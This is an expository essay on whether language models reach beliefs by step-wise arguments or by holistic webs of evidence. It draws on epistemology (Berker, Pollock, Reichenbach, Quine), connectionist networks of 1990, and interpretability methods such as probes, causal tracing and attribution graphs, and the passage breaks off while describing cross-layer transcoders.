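# Do language models reach beliefs by steps or by a web of considerations, and how much of either can a justification graph capture?

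## Two pictures of how a belief is supported, and what a justification graph records

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. People ask these models questions and act on the answers, so it matters what the answers are based on. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has a long-running dispute about what people's beliefs are based on. Some beliefs follow from a short argument, while others seem to rest on many small considerations, none of which would settle the question alone. Interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what an AI system is doing, has had to consider both possibilities in language models, and its diagrams look much like the ones epistemologists draw.

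In this report, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in its answers and internal processing, whether or not it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) uses a similarly broad notion of "generalized" attitudes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. On his account, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and we can study such states without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

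### One belief, explained twice

Suppose someone gives a model an undated letter from England and asks when it was written. The model answers February 1971 or later.

One explanation of the answer is a short argument. The writer mentions paying "ten new pence" for a loaf. New pence are units of Britain's decimal currency, so the price was decimal. British shops switched to decimal prices in February 1971, so the purchase happened then or later. The letter describes the purchase as past, so the letter was also written then or later. The argument has three steps, and each later step depends on the one before it. Support that runs through a few intermediate conclusions in this way is step-wise justification.

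The other explanation relies on many small features of the letter instead of the loaf. The writer uses first names where an earlier correspondent would have used surnames, refers to a supermarket, spells a few words in the newer way, writes short sentences and signs off casually. Each feature is slightly more common in letters from after 1971 than in letters from before, and there may be a hundred such features. None would persuade anybody alone, but together they might make the date close to certain. This is holistic justification, in which many considerations jointly support a belief and none is decisive.

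Some arithmetic shows how the two differ. Suppose the probability that the letter dates from after the changeover starts at 0.5, and the full argument raises it to 0.993. If any one premise is removed (say, that new pence are decimal), the rest no longer lead to the conclusion. The probability then falls back to 0.5 if nothing else bears on the date.

For the hundred small considerations it is easier to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and independent pieces of evidence simply add up on this scale. Let each consideration add 0.05. One of them alone moves the probability from 0.5 to about 0.512, which hardly anyone would notice. A hundred of them give log-odds of 5, and

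probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993.

So the web of habits yields the same confidence as the argument about the loaf. Only the removal of parts tells them apart.

| What remains | Three-step argument | 100 considerations of 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.993 | 0.9933 |
| All but one premise or consideration | 0.5 | 0.9930 |
| Half of the considerations | – | 0.924 |
| Ten of the considerations | – | 0.62 |

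If justification is step-wise, a small cut in one of a few places should make the belief collapse, and cuts elsewhere should do nothing. If it is holistic, no single cut should matter, and confidence should decline gradually as the cuts accumulate. The bottom row of the table shows a problem with drawing the support as a diagram. Someone who picked out ten telling habits from the letter and drew arrows from them to the date would have an accurate picture of ten real considerations, but those would account for a confidence of only 0.62 in a belief that the model holds at 0.993.

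The example simplifies real evidence by treating the considerations as equally weighted and independent. Equal weights are the worst case for a short list. If ten of the considerations contributed 0.3 each and the other ninety shared the remaining 2 units of log-odds, a diagram of the strongest ten would reach a probability of 0.95. Assuming independence can overstate the total support. A writer who uses first names probably also signs off casually, so counting both habits at full weight counts some of the evidence twice. How much of the support a short diagram can capture therefore depends on how unevenly that support is spread, which has to be measured for a given belief in a given model.

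A model may also hold the belief on both grounds. Deleting the sentence about the loaf would then change almost nothing, because the habits of style would be enough to support the date. An experimenter who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the argument had played no part. A belief that survives the loss of a premise may rest on a web of small considerations, or on a second argument that doesn't need that premise.

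### What goes into the graph

A justification graph is a diagram in which the nodes are claims and the links show which claims support which others. Each link runs from a set of premises to a conclusion, because premises often support a conclusion only in combination. The argument about the letter has three links. The first leads from "the price is in new pence" and "new pence are decimal" to "the price is decimal". The second leads from that conclusion and the claim about the shops to the date of the purchase. The third leads from the date of the purchase and the claim that the purchase is past to the date of the letter. A link may also have a number for its strength, and some graphs contain nodes that count against a claim or an inference.

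The most careful treatment of what such drawings mean comes from the philosopher Selim Berker, in *Coherentism via Graphs*, who insists on two questions before anyone reads off a conclusion. What do the nodes stand for, and what do the arrows stand for? Nodes need not be beliefs. Perceptual experiences can support a belief without being beliefs themselves, and a graph that leaves them out has no way to show contact with the world. (For a language model the nearest counterpart is probably the text of the prompt.)

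Arrows in a justification graph are easy to misread because people use them to mean two things at once. An arrow can mean that one claim, if true, supports another, or that justification passes from one belief to the other. Berker's example is a person who believes that he will live forever and that he will live for two hundred more years. The first belief entails the second, so the graph should include an arrow of support between them. But the person has no justification for believing he is immortal, so that belief has none to pass on to the second. A graph can therefore show every relation of support correctly even if none of the beliefs in it is justified.

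Berker distinguishes two ways in which several beliefs can support another. In v-support, named after the shape of the drawing, each belief is enough on its own, as P and Q each support "P or Q". Berker describes this as overdetermination. In y-support, the beliefs provide support only in combination, as P and "if P then Q" together support Q. In mathematical terms, a diagram that includes y-support is a directed hypergraph rather than a directed graph, because one link can start from many nodes.

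Much of this apparatus is meant to defend coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another and not by resting on a foundation. The standard objection is that coherentists approve of arguing in a circle. Berker agrees that a plain circle fails when each belief fully supports the next. If we suppose that not-Q supports not-P whenever P supports Q, then the negations of all the beliefs in the circle form an equally good circle running the other way. An "entwined triad" escapes this objection. It consists of three beliefs, any two of which jointly support the third, with none supporting another alone. Berker also offers a trial definition, on which a set of beliefs and experiences is coherent if every belief in it helps to support every other, always together with some further member and with no unnecessary premises.

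Berker then refutes the definition himself, using three unrelated claims: that you are immortal, that there are infinitely many primes, and that your son's favorite color is red. If you join the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first, any two of the resulting conjunctions entail the remaining one. Believing all three conjunctions therefore satisfies the definition, but it gives you no good reason to expect immortality. Berker concludes that coherence needs more structure, most likely including relations of conflict between beliefs, and he still supports the graphical approach. The counterexample also shows that a dense, orderly pattern of mutual support in a graph extracted from a language model is poor evidence that the beliefs in it deserve credence.

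His term "holistic coherentist" can also mislead. He uses it for someone who denies that justification ever passes from one belief to another. This view is about what the arrows in a graph can mean, and it leaves open how many supports a belief has.

### Strengths, defeaters and the trouble with many weak reasons

The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001) is most useful for its treatment of conflict. Pollock wanted a theory exact enough to run on a computer, and his program OSCAR implemented a version of it. His inference-graphs have support-links, which run from a set of nodes to the node inferred from them, and defeat-links, which run from a node to the node it attacks. There are two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. For example, a postmark of 1965 on the envelope would rebut the date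 of the letter. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between reason and conclusion rather than the conclusion itself. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, but you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Red things also look red under red light, so you have no reason to think the object is some other color, but you have lost your reason for thinking it red. Similarly, learning that the letter comes from a novel set in the future would undercut the ten new pence as evidence of its date.

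Defeat can be partial. If a claim has an argument of strength *x* and its denial has a weaker argument of strength *y*, Pollock sets the claim's degree of justification at *x* − *y* and calls the weaker argument a diminisher. He arrived at this by thinking about lotteries. In a lottery of ten tickets where ticket 1 has one chance in a million and the others share the rest equally, it seems safe to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. If the gap between ticket 1's chance and the others' narrows enough, that conclusion starts to seem doubtful, although nothing has refuted it.

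How to calculate the strength of a chain of steps is more contentious. If three independent steps each hold with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them hold is 0.73. With a hundred independent premises at 0.99, it is only 0.37. Pollock thinks this refutes the probabilistic treatment, since an engineer will readily compute the size of a girder from a hundred separate measurements. He replaces it with a weakest-link rule, under which an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference, so the three-step chain gets 0.9 and the girder calculation 0.99. One can reply that the engineer relies on safety margins, and that the chance of at least one bad measurement among a hundred is substantial. Depending on the rule they use, two people could agree on every node and link of a graph and still derive very different degrees of confidence from it.

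Pollock's view of many weak reasons is hard to reconcile with the holistic picture, because he denies that separate reasons for a conclusion add up. If two undefeated arguments support the same claim, the claim is only as justified as the better argument makes it. When two witnesses seem to make a stronger case than one, he thinks we are using a single new reason, namely how often claims are true when two people assert them. That frequency depends on the community. Agreement is a good sign where people speak independently, but a bad one if they back each other up mainly when they are lying.

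There is some truth in this, since it is the earlier point about double counting. But it leaves no good way to represent the letter's hundred habits in the graph. If each habit is a separate link, Pollock's rule gives the conclusion only as much support as the strongest single habit provides, which is almost none. If all hundred are premises of one link, that link can have the right strength, but in his system a node is defeated as soon as any of its premises is, so losing one trivial habit would defeat the conclusion about the date, as it would in a step-wise argument.

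The remaining option is a separate link for every combination of habits that would be enough to support the belief. Suppose that enough means a probability of at least 0.95, which any 59 of the hundred habits reach and 58 do not. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 59 habits from a hundred, far too many links to draw. A list of a hundred weights and an instruction to add them records the same information in a few lines, but its entries are terms of a sum, not inferences that a reader could inspect one by one.

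### What would justify a belief, and what produced it

The discussion so far applies whether or not the model dated the letter in the way any of these graphs depict. In *Experience and Prediction*, Hans Reichenbach (1938) held that epistemology should not depend on whether a justification matches the actual thinking. He observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating, skips steps, and seldom follows the routes that logic prescribes. On his account, the epistemologist keeps the starting point and end point of a piece of thinking but replaces the real intermediate links with a set of operations that would justify going from one to the other. "Epistemology thus considers a logical substitute rather than real processes", Reichenbach wrote. He called this substitute a rational reconstruction, a term he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

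Reichenbach contrasted the way a mathematician finds a theorem with the way he publishes it, and drew from this two terms that philosophers of science still use. The context of discovery is the finding, including its guesses and detours, and the context of justification is the presentation to a public. Richardson (2006) reads the distinction as an answer to the question of how epistemology differs from psychology, which was then the central question about epistemology itself. Reichenbach concluded that one can never fairly object to an epistemological construction on the grounds that people do not actually think that way. He did not regard the construction as arbitrary, though, because a "postulate of correspondence" ties it to the thinking it replaces. People who see a good reconstruction often feel that they understand what they meant for the first time.

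A justification graph can be a logical or a psychological reconstruction. A logical reconstruction sets out what would justify the belief, whether or not the system reached it that way. A psychological reconstruction sets out what actually produced the belief in the system. The argument from the new pence is a good logical reconstruction of the model's answer even if the model dated the letter by its style. Showing that the sentence about the loaf had no influence would refute the same graph as a psychological reconstruction, but not as a logical one. A logical reconstruction therefore doesn't predict what will happen when somebody alters the model's internal states or edits the letter.

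Epistemologists describe the same gap in a single believer. A person can have a good reason for a belief and yet hold it for some other reason, as when a juror who has seen conclusive fingerprint evidence believes the defendant is guilty because he dislikes the defendant's face. The relation between a belief and the reason for which a person actually holds it is called the basing relation. The juror's belief lacks what is usually called doxastic justification. On the orthodox view, a belief has doxastic justification if and only if the believer has a good reason for it and bases the belief on that reason.

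Demircioğlu (2025), in *The holism of doxastic justification*, argues that this is still not enough. A belief based on a good reason may still be unjustified, because much depends on how the believer uses that reason across a considerable portion of her other beliefs. For example, a reader might date this letter by its new pence but ignore the same clue in every other letter on the desk. If Demircioğlu is right, even a graph that perfectly recorded the causes of one answer would not fully settle whether the model's belief is justified, because that also depends on how the model handles other cases.

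### The web of belief and the stored reason

The image of a web owes most to the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) quotes his 1951 remark that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". The remark rests on holism about confirmation, the view that experience confirms or disconfirms statements only as a group. Suppose the envelope turns up with its postmark of 1965. We would have to give up some belief, but the postmark does not determine which one. We could drop the claim about British shops, the assumption that the envelope and letter belong together, or the belief that the postmark is authentic. On Quine's picture, experience meets the web at its edges, and we choose where to adjust it, usually disturbing as little as we can.

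Quine's thesis is broader than holistic justification as the letter illustrates it. The hundred habits show how many supports one claim can have, whereas Quine's thesis covers every claim, even the conclusion of a three-step argument, because each step depends on unstated background assumptions. A graph of a few nodes therefore records at most part of the web.

Holism about meaning is a still stronger doctrine, on which changing the meaning of any one word changes the meanings of all the others. It would complicate removing one part of a justification graph and observing the rest. If what a model means by "letter" shifts whenever it gives up a belief about letters, the claim at the end of the graph is not quite the same claim after the removal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many holists answer this sort of worry by requiring only that meanings be similar, not identical.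 A justification graph seems to need its claims to keep at least similar meanings when a part is removed.

Computer scientists, meanwhile, had built programs that store the graph explicitly. Jon Doyle described his truth maintenance system in 1979, partly under Quine's influence, and *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) defends it against its philosophical critics. The system stores reasons and nodes, which may stand for beliefs. Each reason has an inlist, an outlist and a consequent. The program must accept the consequent whenever it accepts everything on the inlist and nothing on the outlist. A reason for dating the letter could have "the price is decimal" and "shops changed over in 1971" on its inlist, and "the letter is fiction" on its outlist. If the program then accepted that the letter is fiction, that reason would no longer support the date.

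The program must accept a node whenever one of its stored reasons is satisfied, and every accepted node needs a non-circular chain of reasons behind it. When a belief loses one of its justifications, the program keeps the belief if an independent justification remains and drops it otherwise. Logical and psychological reconstruction coincide in such a system by design, because the stored reasons that would justify a belief under the program's rules are also the reasons the program keeps it.

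People do not seem to work this way. The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected in a 1986 book that people do not keep track of the justifications for their beliefs, and Peter Gärdenfors made the same objection in 1990. In setting out their case, Doyle reports experiments showing that people rarely remember their reasons. For example, you may know that a restaurant is good but have no idea who told you. Harman and Gärdenfors preferred a coherence approach, in which an agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with its other beliefs, regardless of the belief's origin, and gives up as little as possible when it learns something new.

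The approaches can give different results when a reason is retracted. If the model or the person learns that a forger added the line about the loaf, Doyle's rules remove a date that had no other reason, while the coherence approach may keep it because nothing now contradicts it.

Gärdenfors added that storing reasons takes a lot of resources, and that an agent could do without them by ranking its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give each one up. Doyle answered that a ranking rich enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves, and that recording reasons is the most direct way to build a coherence system on a machine. This is a good reply about engineering, but it does little to show that a system without a store of reasons has a hidden one. A language model looks much more like Harman's forgetful person than like Doyle's program. Training adjusts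 the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, a little at a time over an enormous quantity of text, without supplying a list of reasons for each belief. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued around 1990 that in some networks even individual beliefs have no separate place in the weights.

### Logging a model's reasons

If the model keeps no record, perhaps an outside observer can make one. Chalmers asks interpretability researchers to work on thought logging, in which a second system would take the computational facts about a model and produce a running list of the model's beliefs, goals, probabilities and other attitudes. In his chess example, the log shows the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move.

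He distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights and which may stay inactive for long periods. A log of a system's attitudes probably can't be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log could cover the active attitudes, the most significant ones, or those that answer a query.

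Reason logging would also add support links from earlier attitudes to later ones wherever the earlier attitude "plays a substantial role in the formation of" the later. Mechanism logging would add the internal mechanisms responsible. Chalmers proposes this as a program for decades of research and doesn't claim to have a working example. Researchers have since built related methods that do part of this, such as attribution graphs, which estimate how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output.

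By that wording, a reason log is a psychological reconstruction, because it includes a link only if the link played a substantial role in forming the belief. In the three-step argument, every premise plays a substantial role, so the log would be short and complete. Each of the hundred habits, however, supplies only one hundredth of the log-odds. If the threshold for "substantial" is above that share, the log is empty even though the belief is held at 0.993, and if it is below, the log has a hundred lines that each explain little. A reason log would thus be most informative about beliefs with step-wise support. An empty entry would be ambiguous, because the model could have had no grounds for the belief or a great many.

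### What there is to look at in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another computation transforms each list. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. One run from the input text to that prediction is called a forward pass. To write a whole answer, the model makes repeated passes, adding each token it produces to the input for the next pass.

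A model's hidden states change with every prompt while its weights stay fixed, so the hidden states are the natural place to look for an intermediate conclusion such as "the price is decimal". The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the hidden states that they can interpret, such as "British currency" or "informal tone". A feature is closer to a concept than to a claim, and Chalmers stresses the difference: if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

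Researchers can look for information in a network's hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read off a particular fact. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Their probes could tell from its internal activity whether there was a black tile on a given square. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it, much as the juror had seen the fingerprints without relying on them.

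To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers change an internal state, a sentence or a weight and observe what changes downstream. In the Othello network, they changed the internal activity to represent a white tile in place of a black one, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board. Another intervention, causal tracing, corrupts the hidden states for part of a prompt until the model loses the right answer, then restores the original states one place at a time to find which of them bring the answer back. These are the removals and replacements from the letter example, applied to a real system, and their results are ambiguous in the same way. If removing a part has no effect, that part may have been unused, one support among a hundred, or an argument backed up by another.

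Many models also produce a more readable record called a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning written before the answer. Each new token joins the input for the next forward pass, so a written intermediate conclusion can affect what the model writes next, and the model can take more steps in sequence than a single pass through the layers allows. But the model has learned to produce plausible text, and the passage may not show how it reached the answer. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output its faithfulness. For example, a model could write out a correct argument from the new pence after the short sentences and the first names had already determined its answer about the date.

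## A small network of 1990 that stored sixteen propositions

A graph of what actually produced an answer needs separate beliefs as its nodes. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some neural networks have no separate beliefs, and trained a very small one to illustrate this.

Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each unit holds a single number, its activation, and passes it through weighted connections to the next tier. If every unit connects to every unit in the next tier, the network has 68 weights. Each hidden or output unit also has a bias, a constant added to its input, so everything the network learned was stored in 73 numbers.

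The sixteen propositions were simple sentences about dogs, cats and fish. Each had a code of sixteen binary digits, one per input unit. The first eight digits stood for the animal and the last eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ten of the sentences were true and six, such as "Cats have gills", were false. The authors used back propagation, an algorithm that adjusts weights and biases step by step to reduce errors in the output. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B the same way on these sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

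### The argument from shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues argue that ordinary explanations of behavior assume three things about beliefs. First, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is the belief that some particular thing is so. Third, each belief can play a causal role in producing other beliefs and behavior. They call this combination propositional modularity. It is compatible with a good deal of holism, since Henry couldn't have a belief about the keys without many others about cars and refrigerators.

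Their example of the causal role is Inspector Clouseau. The butler said that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which of these he relied on, and epistemologists want to know that fact when they ask what a belief is based on.

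The argument then goes as follows.

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be discrete, interpretable states, any of which can be active in one inference and idle in the next.
2. Network A has no such states. Any given weight helps to encode many propositions, and the information about any one proposition lies scattered over the network.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition helped to cause an answer.
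4. If networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, then human memory contains nothing that we could identify with beliefs as common sense conceives them.

The last step requires the networks to be a psychological theory that competes with other theories of memory, not a description of the hardware that runs some other program. Ramsey and colleagues also admit that it is a judgment call when a theory's failure shows that the things it describes don't exist. Copernicus did not show that Ptolemy's planets were unreal, but chemists did stop believing in phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues defend only the conditional claim and take no position on whether human memory is like Network A.

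In an older model of memory that stores labeled sentences, anyone could point to the added sentence about fish eggs. Networks A and B differ in many ways throughout, and the authors see no systematic match between these differences and the added proposition. Networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists would differ again. All of them would store "Dogs have fur", but their weights and activations would have nothing in common, and the authors call such a class "a chaotically disjunctive set".

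### A pattern in the codes

Critics complained that such a network merely memorizes. Ramsey and colleagues replied that Network A also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", two sentences outside its training. The way the sentences were coded could explain how it did this. In all sixteen training sentences, input units 9 and 10 stay off, and units 11 to 16 switch on in pairs.

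| Property | Units 11–12 | Units 13–14 | Units 15–16 | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | on | off | off | false | not trained | true |
| Fins | off | on | off | false | false | true |
| Gills | off | off | on | not trained | false | true |
| Legs | on | on | off | true | not trained | false |
| Paws | on | off | on | true | true | not trained |
| Fur | off | on | on | true | true | not trained |
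| Fleas | on | on | on | true | true | false |

Each property of dogs and cats switches on two or three pairs, and each property of fish switches on one, so a single rule gives every training answer and both new ones. Let *c* be the number of pairs that are on, and let *f* be 1 for fish and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit could switch on when *c* − 3*f* is above 1.5, which happens when a dog or cat has a mammal's property. Another could switch on when 3*f* − *c* is above 1.5, which happens when a fish has a fish's property. The output is "true" if either unit is on.

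Back propagation may have found a solution quite different from this one. But a network of the same size could do the whole task with two interpretable hidden units, each standing for an intermediate conclusion, and it would still have no part for "Dogs have fur" alone. So a network without a separate part for each proposition can still have discrete, interpretable parts, which may stand for generalizations from which the individual answers follow.

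### Looking for beliefs in the activations

The philosopher Andy Clark and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky both looked for discrete structure in a network's activations, where it can appear even if the same weights store all the network's knowledge. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, apparently percentages of full activation. These values are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. The output unit takes a fixed weighted sum of the four activations, so the points for true sentences all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the points for false ones on the other. Every successfully trained network of this design has such a boundary, so the networks in the "chaotic" set do have a common feature, though a minor one, since being on the true side amounts to producing the right answer.

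Ramsey and colleagues answer that activation patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time. A critic might instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the dispositions behind different patterns are inseparable, so one can't be active while another is idle.

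As an account of stored belief in Network A, this seems largely right. But Clouseau's case concerns what was active during one inference, and a passing state is the right thing to look for there. Network A could never display such a case, because it judges one proposition at a time and never draws a conclusion from two beliefs. A transformer's hidden states could hold several claims at once. Chalmers describes an analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, that re-expressed its hidden states in terms of 34 million possible features, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. The analysis at least distinguishes active features from dormant ones. But slightly less than half of the features seemed interpretable, and many of those were concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than claims.

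### Shared weights and separate causes

Forster and Saidel (1994) argue in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* that one representation can be active without activating the others stored in the same nodes and connections. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume the opposite, and they offer a concrete model as a counterexample.

Network A partly supports them. An input unit that is off contributes nothing, whatever its weights. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the sixteen inputs, so half of the 64 weights between the input and hidden units have no effect when the network judges it. "Fish have scales" switches on six inputs and shares only two of them with "Dogs have fur". Many of the weights that store the answer about scales therefore have no effect on the answer about fur. But this separates words better than beliefs, because "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six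 of their eight inputs, and every sentence passes through the same four hidden units.

"Fish have eggs" is an exception because its code uses input units 9 and 10, which are off in the other sixteen sentences. An experimenter could make its answer false by changing only the eight weights that lead from those two inputs to the hidden units, and the other sixteen answers would stay the same. This would remove the added proposition from Network B as cleanly as Henry lost his belief about the keys. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a covert system of discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument. But one sentence that has its own weights by an accident of coding is hardly a system, and "Dogs have eggs" would use the same weights. For the other propositions, an experimenter would have to spread the change over many weights. Some combination would probably work, at least for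 small shifts in a single answer, because there are 73 numbers to adjust and only sixteen or seventeen answers to control.

### Belief without separate parts

One can also resist the argument by rejecting its opening premise. Philosophers in the tradition of Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett treat belief as a matter of how a whole system behaves or would behave, so nothing inside it has to correspond to each belief. Chalmers likewise holds that a neural network can have propositional attitudes without an architecture built around them. On this view, Network A believes that dogs have fur because it reliably treats the sentence as true, and it does not matter that the weights are shared.

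This reply lets us keep attributing beliefs, but not say which of them led to a conclusion. If "believes that the hotel is closed" only describes an overall pattern of behavior, we can still predict that Clouseau will doubt the butler, but we can no longer distinguish doubting him because of the hotel from doubting him because of the train. We need that distinction for a reason log, and for any graph meant to reconstruct how someone actually reasoned.

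We can reconstruct a reasonable argument by analogy from the sentences in Network A's training: cats have fur, paws and fleas, as dogs do, and dogs have legs, so cats probably have legs too. This argument supports the network's answer about cats even if nothing inside the network corresponds to it.

### Tacit knowledge in language models

In the same year, the philosopher Martin Davies asked what it would take for a network to know a rule that nobody had written into it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies his answer to transformers. Davies wanted something between explicit knowledge, where a system consults a stored rule, and mere conformity, where its behavior happens to fit one. He called it tacit knowledge and set three conditions:

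- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs must represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** where several inputs and outputs fit a common pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism must account for them all. For example, different questions about the Eiffel Tower's location should reach "Paris" through the same mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs with similar meanings must share some property that engages the common mechanism.

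A network that had memorized the answer to each question separately could give the same answers. An intervention would reveal the difference, because changing a common factor alters all the answers about the tower, while changing one memorized question-answer pair alters only that answer.

Davies thought that distributed networks fail the condition on syntactic structure. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single property. Budding weakens the condition. A transformer's embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, gives words with similar meanings similar lists, and she argues that this similarity is enough for the transformer to process them similarly. In most transformers, the embedding layer gives a token the same list wherever it appears, and attention adds context later. The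 weaker condition is therefore needed mainly for paraphrases that use different words.

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited single facts in a language model. They found that the model's answers to paraphrases usually changed to match the edit, while its unrelated answers usually stayed the same. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits changed unrelated answers or failed to change related ones, and the model, GPT-J, is an early one. Other researchers also found that edits at different layers worked about as well, so the common factor may not be where Meng's group located it.

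Budding's case bears on only part of propositional modularity. If researchers can change a fact on its own, it is discrete in the way Henry's belief about the keys is. But Davies does not require the common factor to have an interpretation, and showing that this factor handles many phrasings of one question does not show which of two stored facts a model used in a particular inference. Researchers cannot even test Network A for a common factor behind a single fact, because each of its propositions has exactly one input and so no paraphrases.

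### Parts that behave almost like symbols

Neural networks don't have to spread all their information widely. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, notes that the functions inside them allow both continuous and near-discrete processing. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many older networks used, responds gradually to inputs near zero but flattens out for large positive or negative ones, where a unit acts almost like a switch. She calls behavior near-discrete when a small part of a network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. Other parts may also be involved.

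Several of her examples come from interventions on networks. In a translation network, changing one neuron turned the French for "supported" from past to present tense. Researchers also traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) detect the repeated name, others keep it from being copied, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary". Some neurons also recur across different instances of the same model, which counts against the idea that networks with the same knowledge never share recognizable parts.

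The same research also found much overlap in what the parts of a network do. After the experimenters disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over some of the work. By one count, about 90 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things. Boleda also draws her evidence mostly from grammar and describes word meaning as far more distributed. She shows that training can produce parts of the kind that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A, but a neuron for the past tense is very different from a belief that the hotel is closed.

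### An experiment on Clouseau's inference

Researchers could put a modern model in Clouseau's position. They would train it on many facts about an invented village, including that the hotel closes for the winter and that the morning train no longer runs. Then they would give it the butler's statement and ask whether he is telling the truth. While it answers, they would suppress the patterns in its hidden states that represent one fact or the other, without changing its weights.

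| Hotel fact suppressed | Train fact suppressed | Both suppressed | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion lost | Conclusion kept | Conclusion lost | It relied on the hotel |
| Conclusion kept | Conclusion lost | Conclusion lost | It relied on the train |
| Conclusion kept | Conclusion kept | Conclusion lost | Either fact was enough |
| Slightly less confident | Slightly less confident | A little less confident still | Two considerations among many |
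| Conclusion lost | Conclusion lost | Conclusion lost | It needed both, or the method cannot separate them |

To resolve the ambiguity in the bottom row, the researchers would ask the model whether the train runs while they suppress the hotel fact. The model should still be able to answer. They would also have to check for backups like the ones in GPT-2 small.

The strongest evidence against Ramsey and colleagues would be a model that held both beliefs throughout but relied on the one about the hotel under some wordings of the question and the one about the train under others. Their view would gain support if every attempt to suppress one fact disturbed the other, even with better methods, though this would not prove that the two facts are inseparable. Either result might hold only for the facts tested, since even within grammar the translation network spread gender and number over more neurons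 than tense.

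## The capital of the state containing Dallas: an inferential step found inside the network

To test an inference like Clouseau's, researchers need a model that reaches a conclusion from two facts, and a way to disturb each fact separately. A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came fairly close to such a test in March 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released the previous October, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin", assigning it a probability of 98 percent.

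The obvious justification for "Austin" has two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. But the model might have learned in training to complete similar sentences with "Austin", without representing Texas. The answer would be the same either way, so distinguishing the two possibilities requires examining the forward pass that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step and also used a shortcut that bypassed it. The evidence is an attribution graph and interventions that test the graph.

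### Building an attribution graph

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons is hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Each of its units, called features, reads the hidden state at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalizes the transcoder for inaccurate predictions and for having many active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

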